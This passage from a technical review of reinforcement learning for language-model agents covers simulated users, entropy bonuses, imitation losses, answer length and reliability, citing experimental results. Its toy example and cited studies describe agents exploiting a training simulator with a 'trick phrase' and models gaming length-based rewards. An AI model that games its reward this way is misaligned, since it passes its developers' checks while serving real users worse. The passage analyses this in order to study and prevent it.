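*LOGIGEN*, by a team mostly at the Chinese company Baidu, tested whether a more varied simulator reduces this problem. The team trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on customer service tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user for both, with a sampling temperature of 0.1 for one copy and 1.0 for the other.

Lowering the temperature makes a simulator far more predictable. If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1.0, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the probability of the first to 99.9%. An agent that faces a simulated user at this temperature can rely on getting the same response to the same phrase.

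The agent trained with the predictable user learned faster and earned more training reward. Its scores stayed high in tests with DeepSeek-V3.2. But when GPT-4.1 played the user, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied user earned less reward during training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

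The team interpret the fall as overfitting to the training simulator's phrasing. They do not report repeated runs, and a single change of temperature is weak evidence of how much variety is enough.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, included people in their tests. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, changing only the user simulator. One simulator was a larger Qwen model instructed to play a user, and another was the same larger model fine-tuned on messages people had written to chatbots. The results below, on a scale of 0 to 100, are based on language-model judges' scores of the conversations.

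| Simulator in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator, unseen in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Training with the role-playing simulator improved the assistant's score by 20 points in conversations with that simulator, but by only 12 points with either of the other two simulators. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did as well with the role-playing simulator, although it had not been trained with it.

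Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to work on a writing task for at least five turns, choosing between two assistants' responses at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time.

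Both trained assistants had learned from the same judges, so overfitting to those judges cannot by itself explain why only one improved for people. The study also shows the limits of testing with other simulators. A 12-point gain with an unseen simulator came with no detectable gain with people, although the two tests used different tasks and scoring.

More variety in the role-playing simulator helped somewhat. On WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, the assistant trained with basic role-play beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting the training conversations with real users' first messages raised this to 59.9%, and giving the simulator random personas raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4% of the time, or 75.0% when that simulator was built on a larger model. Using a larger model for role-play did not significantly improve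 the results.

Simulators can also make a task look easier or harder than it is. *MIMESIS* compares real and simulated users for a fixed GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users but with 82.4% to 84.4% of users played by frontier models. Its success rate was about 15 percentage points lower with two small pretrained models as users than with real users. The agent did not train on these simulators, so the differences reflect the users' behaviour and not overfitting.

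*MIMESIS*, from Meta, trained a user simulator on human conversations, users' descriptions of their thoughts, and 13 difficult behaviours, such as changing requirements or refusing to clarify. It then trained one agent with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user. It tested both agents in eight environments, three of which were new to them, with nine unseen simulators. The first agent averaged 29.5 and the second 26.1. The first scored higher with all nine simulators, by 1.5 to 4.6 points.

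Some agents do not overfit to their simulator. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen models learned to play Twenty Questions with Qwen3-14B answering. Their success rates held up when much larger models gave the answers. Yes-or-no answers leave a simulator little room for habits that an agent could exploit, which may explain why this result differs from those in customer service.

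### A varied simulator is not a varied policy

The simulator's variety determines which replies an agent must handle, while the policy's entropy determines how many different things the agent tries. An agent that always asks the same question can still produce varied transcripts if the simulated user's answers vary, so varied transcripts are not evidence that the policy is varied.

A small example shows how the two differ. Suppose an agent can use a trick phrase or ask a proper question. The trick works 90% of the time with the training simulator but only 10% of the time with people, while the question works 60% of the time with both. The untrained agent uses each half the time. The table shows the best policy under each reward objective and the policy after one round of imitation.

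| Training | Use of the trick | Success with the simulator | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 35% |
| Reward only | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Reward + entropy bonus, coefficient 0.1 | 95% | 89% | 12% |
| Reward + entropy bonus, coefficient 1 | 57% | 77% | 31% |
| Imitating successes with the simulator | 60% | 78% | 30% |
| Imitating successes with people | 14% | 64% | 53% |
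| Reward only, varied simulator | 0% | 60% | 60% |

In the last row, half the simulated users respond to the trick as people do. The trick then works only 50% of the time in training, so asking the proper question earns more reward. The agent earns less training reward than with the original simulator but does better with people, as in the *LOGIGEN* experiment.

An entropy bonus reduces the damage by making the agent use the trick less often, but it cannot make the agent prefer the question. Imitating conversations that succeeded with the simulator copies the simulator's bias, and repeated rounds would make the trick more and more common. Imitating successful conversations with people helps because they contain information that the simulator lacks.

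The two kinds of variety can still support each other. A policy that has collapsed onto the trick never asks the question, so training cannot reinforce the question even though it works better with a varied simulator. An entropy bonus could keep the policy asking the question occasionally, for long enough that training reinforces it.

Extra variety in the policy is also a disadvantage when each customer gets only one conversation. One 32-billion-parameter model in *LOGIGEN* completed retail tasks 81.6% of the time on average, but succeeded in all four attempts on only 56.1% of tasks. An entropy bonus does not provide the consistency this model lacked.

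### Evidence on the loss terms in conversation

None of these simulator experiments compares the same agent with and without an entropy bonus, or with and without reward-weighted imitation. A controlled test would keep the training simulator fixed, change one loss term, and measure the results with people and with simulators not used in training. Without such a test, better scores from a more realistic simulator don't show whether either loss would have helped.

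The nearest test of imitation is the coached self-distillation in *MIMESIS*, the added loss based on advice from the simulated user's thoughts and replies. A copy of the agent evaluates the original response with this advice in view, and each token gets the weight

$$g = \sigma\big(b\,[\log\pi_{\text{coached}} - \log\pi]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $b$ sets the sensitivity. With $b = 1$, a token whose probability doubles under coaching gets a weight of 2/3, one whose probability halves gets 1/3, and an unchanged token gets 1/2. The loss is $-g\log\pi$.

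Because the agent imitates its own fresh responses, equal weights would have no effect on average. Unequal weights move the policy towards tokens that the advice favours. The loss has the same form as in reward-weighted imitation, but the weights come from the simulated user's reactions instead of the task reward.

With the simulator unchanged, this loss raised the agent's average score with the nine unseen simulators from 29.5 to 31.1. The agent improved with every one of them, by 0.2 to 2.6 points, so feedback from one simulator's private thoughts did not make it worse with others, although that was a risk.

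This does not establish that the loss reduced overfitting. Coaching also raised the reward with the training simulator, so the agent may simply have learned more overall. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to compare the gains with the training simulator and the unseen ones on the same scale. The agents' final tests also used only simulated users.

*LOGIGEN* also compares imitation alone with imitation followed by GRPO. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only by imitating 20,000 successful conversations by a stronger agent scored 77.5% on τ²-Bench. One that imitated about 3,000 and then trained with GRPO scored 79.5%. For the 8-billion-parameter versions, the scores were 72.1% and 71.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both kinds of training and in the test, so these scores do not show which method would lose more performance with a different user.

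The closest evidence on methods that control entropy comes from *ICPO* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), which adapts school mathematics problems into conversations where a simulated user reveals the conditions gradually. Models that answer too early tend to hold on to their first assumptions. Training used separate written problems without a simulated user, so the test confronted every method with an unfamiliar kind of interaction.

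| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Accuracy in conversation |
|---|---|
| None | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 47.2% |
| GRPO + KL-Cov | 47.7% |
| GRPO + raised upper clipping limit | 48.9% |
| GRPO + Clip-Cov | 50.2% |
| RL-PLUS | 51.6% |
| ICPO | 55.4% |

The three methods that control entropy improved on GRPO by 0.5 to 3.0 points. RL-PLUS, which also learns from outside solutions, gained 4.4 points. These gains suggest that avoiding entropy collapse can help in unfamiliar conversations, but the comparison does not include a plain entropy bonus. It also cannot measure simulator overfitting, because the models were not trained with a simulator.

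ICPO removes one or two conditions from some training problems and rewards the model for asking a question, expressing doubt or declining to answer. With these changes, entropy stayed near 0.3 during training, compared with about 0.1 under ordinary GRPO.

The paper's headline improvement of 75% matches the average relative gain over the untrained models. ICPO's accuracy in conversation was 8.2 points higher than ordinary GRPO's for the 7B model and 6.7 points higher for a 1.5B model. The entropy methods all gained less with the 7B model, probably because they preserve variety of any kind, while ICPO rewards the specific behaviour that an incomplete question calls for.

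## Longer answers, incoherent text and other side effects

An entropy bonus can make a model write longer answers, which take more compute to generate and longer to read. The size of this effect depends partly on where the training code adds the bonus.

### How a bonus can pay for length

If the bonus is part of the reward, every sampled token adds $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta$, which on average equals $\alpha$ times the entropy at that position. These bonuses add up over the answer. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and an entropy of 0.3 nats per token, 100 extra tokens add 0.3 to the reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, about 333 extra tokens add as much reward as getting the answer right.

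*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* removes this incentive by dividing the entropy term by the number of tokens, $|y|$:

$$r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \frac{\alpha}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. An answer with 0.3 nats per token now earns a bonus of 0.003 at any length. A KL penalty has less need of this correction, because an extra token costs and earns nothing if the policy and the reference give it the same probability.

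Dividing the entropy bonus by length weakens the incentive to add text but doesn't remove it, since extra text still raises the average if it is less predictable than the rest. Suppose the coefficient is 0.01, a 200-token answer averages 0.3 nats per token, and the model adds 100 tokens at 1 nat each. The summed bonus rises from 0.6 to 1.6, and the averaged one from 0.003 to 0.0053. However, developers may need a larger coefficient for an averaged bonus to have any effect, which strengthens the incentive again.

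The same arithmetic applies with the opposite sign to methods that reward low entropy. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) subtracts the summed entropy from the reward, so a long answer loses reward with every uncertain token. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses the average instead, which a model can lower by adding predictable text. For example, adding 900 tokens at 0.01 nats each to 100 tokens at 0.3 nats lowers the average from 0.3 to 0.039.

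This may explain a failure in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where a model trained on a token-entropy reward gradually began to produce degenerate text of maximum length. Its accuracy fell from a peak of 16.6% to 13.9%. Its answers grew from 7,290 to about 8,100 tokens while entropy approached zero, so long answers do not prove that entropy is high.

Many reasoning experiments include the entropy bonus in the loss, averaged over tokens. This makes the incentive for longer answers weaker and less direct, because earlier tokens get no credit for leading to a longer answer.

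The bonus can still change length through the token that ends the text. At the end of a finished answer, the model may give this token a probability of 99%. The bonus lowers that probability, which makes answers longer. Everywhere else the end token has almost no probability, and the bonus raises it, which can end answers too early. If the chance of an accidental stop reached 0.1% per token, 39% of answers would end before token 500.

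*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) suggests another reason why text may get longer. When the first-token probabilities are flat, informative tokens don't stand out, and the model tends to pick a safe token, such as one that begins to repeat the question. Such a token often cannot end a sentence, so the model has to keep writing.

### Measured lengths

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tracked answer length over 2,000 training steps. Under GRPO, answers grew until about step 1,000 and then shortened slightly. With advantage shaping, their alternative to an entropy bonus, answers kept growing and ended up longer than with either GRPO or a plain bonus.

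Yet the model trained with advantage shaping had the lowest entropy of the three. Its answers probably grew longer because the method reinforces the kinds of tokens where the model starts out uncertain, such as connecting words like "however" and the tokens in sentences that check earlier work. The trained model used both these words and these sentences more often and with more confidence. On the test problems, its answers were much longer than GRPO's but about as repetitive.

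Deng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *I²B-LPO*, report the opposite order. The table gives average tokens per answer.

| Model and test | GRPO | Plain bonus | Advantage shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 661 | 1,802 | 1,223 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OlympiadBench | 762 | 1,823 | 1,894 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 776 | 2,358 | 1,424 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 1,292 | 3,198 | 2,187 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH500 | 825 | 2,387 | 1,626 |
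| Qwen3-14B, OlympiadBench | 894 | 1,880 | 1,709 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 1,437 | 2,963 | 2,265 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 2,045 | 4,285 | 2,287 |

The plain bonus made answers two to three times as long and raised accuracy by one to four points. Deng and colleagues describe much of the added text as commentary unrelated to the problem.

This comparison may be unreliable because several accuracies for the 7B model are identical to those in Cheng, Huang and colleagues' paper, including the plain bonus's 57.4% on MATH500 with one attempt and 70.4% with sixteen. Deng and colleagues may have taken these scores from the earlier paper and measured length on other runs. If so, the table cannot show how the extra tokens affected accuracy.

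*PEAR* (2025) also compares existing reasoning models and finds that those with higher average entropy write longer answers, in every model family and benchmark examined. This correlation does not show that raising entropy makes answers longer, because hard problems can increase both entropy and length.

In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), entropy and answer length fell together when a model earned rewards only for right answers. An extra reward for formatting kept both higher, but final accuracy was about the same. Nearly all the longer answers contained Python code, but the model did not work through the code step by step to find the answer.

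### Other reasons why answers grow

A learned reward model may be biased toward long or short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models by having them choose between a right and a wrong answer to school mathematics problems, with the right answer written either concisely or wordily. A DeBERTa reward model chose correctly 49.5% of the time when the right answer was concise and 83.7% when it was wordy. The other four had the opposite bias. For example, the accuracy of one based on Llama fell from 81.2% with concise right answers to 56.2% with wordy ones. Training with the same entropy bonus could therefore lead to longer answers under one reward model and shorter ones under another.

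GRPO's averaging also affects answer length. The original version averages the loss within each answer before averaging over answers, so each token in a long answer has less weight. With the earlier advantage of +1.73, each token of a right answer gets a weight of 0.017 if the answer has 100 tokens, but only 0.0017 if it has 1,000. This favours short right answers. The advantage of −0.58 for a wrong answer is also divided by length, so the penalty per token is smaller when the answer is long.

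According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), training shortens answers when accuracy is high and lengthens them when it is low. The effect is modest in GRPO and stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues avoided this length effect by averaging over all tokens in the batch.

The design of the reward alone can make answers shorter or longer. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model whose answers shrank to almost nothing under ordinary GRPO. With a richer reward, they kept growing until the developers added a length penalty.

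Some growth in answer length is useful, because a model may need more steps to solve a hard problem. In one example from Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the GRPO model gave a wrong answer in 725 tokens, while the model with advantage shaping worked through several cases and found the right answer in 3,023. But Deng and colleagues found that answers under plain GRPO kept getting longer and more repetitive after accuracy had levelled off.

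To isolate the effect of the entropy bonus, an experiment would have to change only the entropy coefficient, keep the starting model, reward, length limit, clipping and loss averaging the same, and include several runs per setting. It should report the lengths of right and wrong answers separately, along with repetition and the share of answers that reach the length limit.

*ERPO* (2026) shows why that last figure matters. In two variants of GRPO, the share of training answers that were cut off at the length limit rose from under 7% to more than 45%, while the answers that finished shrank from about 670 tokens to 495. Anyone who looked only at finished answers would have concluded that the models had become more concise. On the benchmarks, truncated answers were right less than 2% of the time, compared with about 14% for finished answers.

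A fair comparison of accuracy also has to account for the number of tokens used. On MATH500, Deng and colleagues' 7B model used 2.7 times as many tokens with the bonus as without it. With the same number of tokens, the GRPO model could answer most questions two or three times and take a majority vote, which might improve accuracy by more than the three points gained from the bonus.

### Length penalties can lower entropy

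Answers can also get shorter when training has no entropy bonus. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with GRPO and a raised upper clipping limit, but no entropy bonus, KL penalty or length penalty. The model's answers still shortened from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000 by step 1,000, while the reward rose.

He and colleagues then repeated the training with a penalty on answers that ran into the last 4,000 tokens of the allowed length. Entropy dropped to 0.5–0.6, compared with 1.2–1.4 without the penalty, and accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. They think the penalty made the model settle on short answers before it had explored what worked.

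Lower entropy may not be the whole explanation. A third run kept the penalty but used a more lenient program to check answers. Entropy was again 0.5–0.6, but accuracy reached only 45%. The experiment also covers only one small model, and the same penalty had worked in DAPO.

The strength of a length penalty matters too. *ExpThink* (2026) compares several levels of discount on the reward for long answers. The harshest discount shortened answers from about 7,600 tokens to under 500 within 100 steps, and accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from about 55% to below 35%. With a milder discount, answers shrank to about 2,600 tokens over 364 steps while accuracy rose above 65%.

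*Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a length penalty with an entropy bonus. The penalty applies only to correct answers and is based on how much longer an answer is than the shortest correct one found so far for the same question. If the shortest had 1,000 tokens, a new one with 1,500 is 50% longer and loses 0.05 at a penalty coefficient of 0.1. The entropy coefficient is five times as large for questions the model finds hard as for easy ones.

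Raising the length coefficient lowered entropy, as in *JustRL*. But with both terms, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 20% to 32% fewer tokens on all six mathematics benchmarks than with an ordinary length penalty, and it was more accurate on five of them. On AIME 2024, it scored 53.8% with 6,824 tokens, compared with 50.2% with 9,517 tokens under the ordinary penalty.

The bonus may not deserve the credit for the shorter answers, because the two methods also use different length penalties. The published schedule for the entropy coefficient is another complication. At step $t$ of $T$, the coefficient on easy questions is

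$$\lambda_0\cos(\pi t/T),$$

which reaches zero halfway through training and then turns negative. If the code follows this formula, the second half of training penalises entropy. That would help explain why entropy first rose and then fell in these runs.

Bhateja, in *Information Dense Question Answering for RLHF*, a Stanford student project, also reports shorter answers with an entropy term. The average length of a Llama-7B model's answers fell from 380 to 199, while that of a smaller Pythia model hardly changed. However, the formula in the report lacks the minus sign in the definition of entropy:

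$$\sum_i p(y_i)\log p(y_i).$$

Every term in this sum is zero or negative (a token with probability 0.5 contributes −0.35 before scaling), so adding the sum to the reward penalises long answers. If the code uses the same sign, this penalty would explain the shorter answers, so they would not be evidence that an entropy bonus shortens text.

### Imitation copies length

A model that imitates recorded answers also learns how long they are. The usual imitation loss sums the log-probabilities of all tokens, so long answers contribute more to the gradient. If two equally weighted answers have 200 and 2,000 tokens, the longer one contributes 91% of the terms in that sum.

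A model that fits the data exactly still learns to choose each style half the time, not the long one 91% of the time, because each answer counts once at the first token where the two differ. But if the code averages the loss within each answer, the short answer's token at that point counts ten times as much, and the model learns to choose the short style 91% of the time. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch, as *VAPO* does, keeps the even split.

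Reward weighting shifts answer lengths towards those of successful answers. Imitating successes therefore makes answers longer when long reasoning solves more problems, and shorter when many failures come from hitting the length limit. Self-imitation can also preserve an existing habit. For instance, Zhu and colleagues' positive-only training reinforced the short style their model already had.

Ordinary imitation, without reward weights, can make a model's answers much longer. In Luo and colleagues' benchmark table, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged 3,701 tokens on MATH500 and 10,382 on AIME 2024, compared with 740 and 1,429 for the mathematics model it started from. It also answered 91.3% of MATH500 problems correctly, compared with 63.4% for the starting model, although some of the scores come from other papers and may reflect different test settings.

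Imitation can also shorten conversations. In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two agents on 6,300 filtered conversations with simulated users, who wrote brief messages and revealed their needs gradually. After training, the agents needed fewer turns and tool calls, and their overall scores rose by 4.1% and 15.7%. Efficiency makes up a quarter of that score, but task completion also improved. By contrast, Zeng and colleagues' small models learned to make long searches from a stronger agent.

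None of these experiments measures length while varying only the coefficient of a reward-weighted imitation loss, so the size of the loss's effect on length is unknown. The simplest safeguard is to choose the recorded answers carefully. Luo and colleagues describe earlier methods that sample several solutions from a model and then train it on the concise ones. Where human replies exist, they can set the target length. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) first trains a simulated user to imitate real messages, then penalises it during reinforcement learning if its messages are much longer or shorter than the real ones.

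### Incoherent text

Text can become incoherent when entropy is too high or too low. Deng and colleagues found that a plain entropy bonus pushed the entropy of some tokens above 8 nats, which is equivalent to choosing among about 3,000 equally likely tokens. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the whole policy drifts towards a uniform distribution.

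When entropy is very low, models repeat themselves. In the worst run in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 8.3%, and the model ended with answers of about 8,174 tokens at an entropy of 0.007. Adding a KL penalty in a similar run replaced the overlong answers with very short ones but did not improve final accuracy.

Training without an entropy bonus can also produce incoherent text. In an example from Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the GRPO model trained without any entropy term ended its wrong answer with jumbled phrases about correct sums. Comparing samples from runs with and without the bonus can help show whether the bonus is responsible for bad text.

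One remedy is to exclude unlikely tokens from the entropy bonus, as TRE-P does. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* instead encourages exploration by lowering a conditional entropy, which pushes negligible probabilities further towards zero.

Deng and colleagues score each training answer by its average log-probability plus a multiple of its average entropy, drop the low-scoring answers, and add the score to the objective. On MATH, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, from 19.5 to 13.1 and raised accuracy from 66.7% to 81.5%. The gain in accuracy is more informative than the drop in perplexity, which is partly built into the method because the score rewards probable text.

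### Reliability and tuning cost

A model with more varied answers can also be less dependable. Suppose two models each solve 80% of tasks on average. The first always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the second has an 80% chance of solving each task. With four attempts per task, the first model succeeds every time on 80% of tasks and never on the others. The second succeeds at least once on 99.8% of tasks, but every time on only 41%.

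The second model scores higher on pass@k, which does not reveal its inconsistency. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues all report mean accuracy and pass@k, but not how often every attempt succeeds, so they do not measure this inconsistency. Extra variety does not guarantee a better pass@k. In Deng and colleagues' results for Qwen3-14B on AIME 2024, the plain bonus raised mean accuracy from 34.4% to 37.3% but lowered pass@256 from 67.8% to 58.9%.

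Developers can lower the sampling temperature after training, which makes answers more consistent without reducing exploration during training. For questions with a single checkable answer, they can also take a majority vote over several attempts, which uses more compute per question.

Training runs can be unreliable too, and checking this is expensive. Çağatan and Akgün's single runs, for instance, already covered more than 40 configurations.

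Settings also transfer poorly. In *Magistral*, the same coefficient had opposite effects on two datasets. Even with advantage shaping, which was designed to need little tuning, the effect of the coefficient can depend on the algorithm. Cheng, Huang and colleagues got average scores of 52.1 and 52.0 under GRPO with coefficients of 0.1 and 0.4, but 51.9 and 47.1 under PPO with the same two values.

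A full search over entropy coefficients can take more compute than the training itself. Training each model took He and colleagues about 15 days on 32 GPUs, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours. Testing six coefficients at that scale would take about 69,000 GPU-hours, and more if the bonus made answers longer. Short pilot runs use less compute but can miss late failures, such as the entropy spike that Cheng, Huang and colleagues saw after step 1,500.

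Starting without a bonus and adding one only if entropy collapses takes less compute. The recipe from He et al. controlled entropy only by raising the clipping limit, and it averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks. ProRL-V2, a more complicated recipe, averaged 53.1% from the same starting model with about twice as many training tokens.
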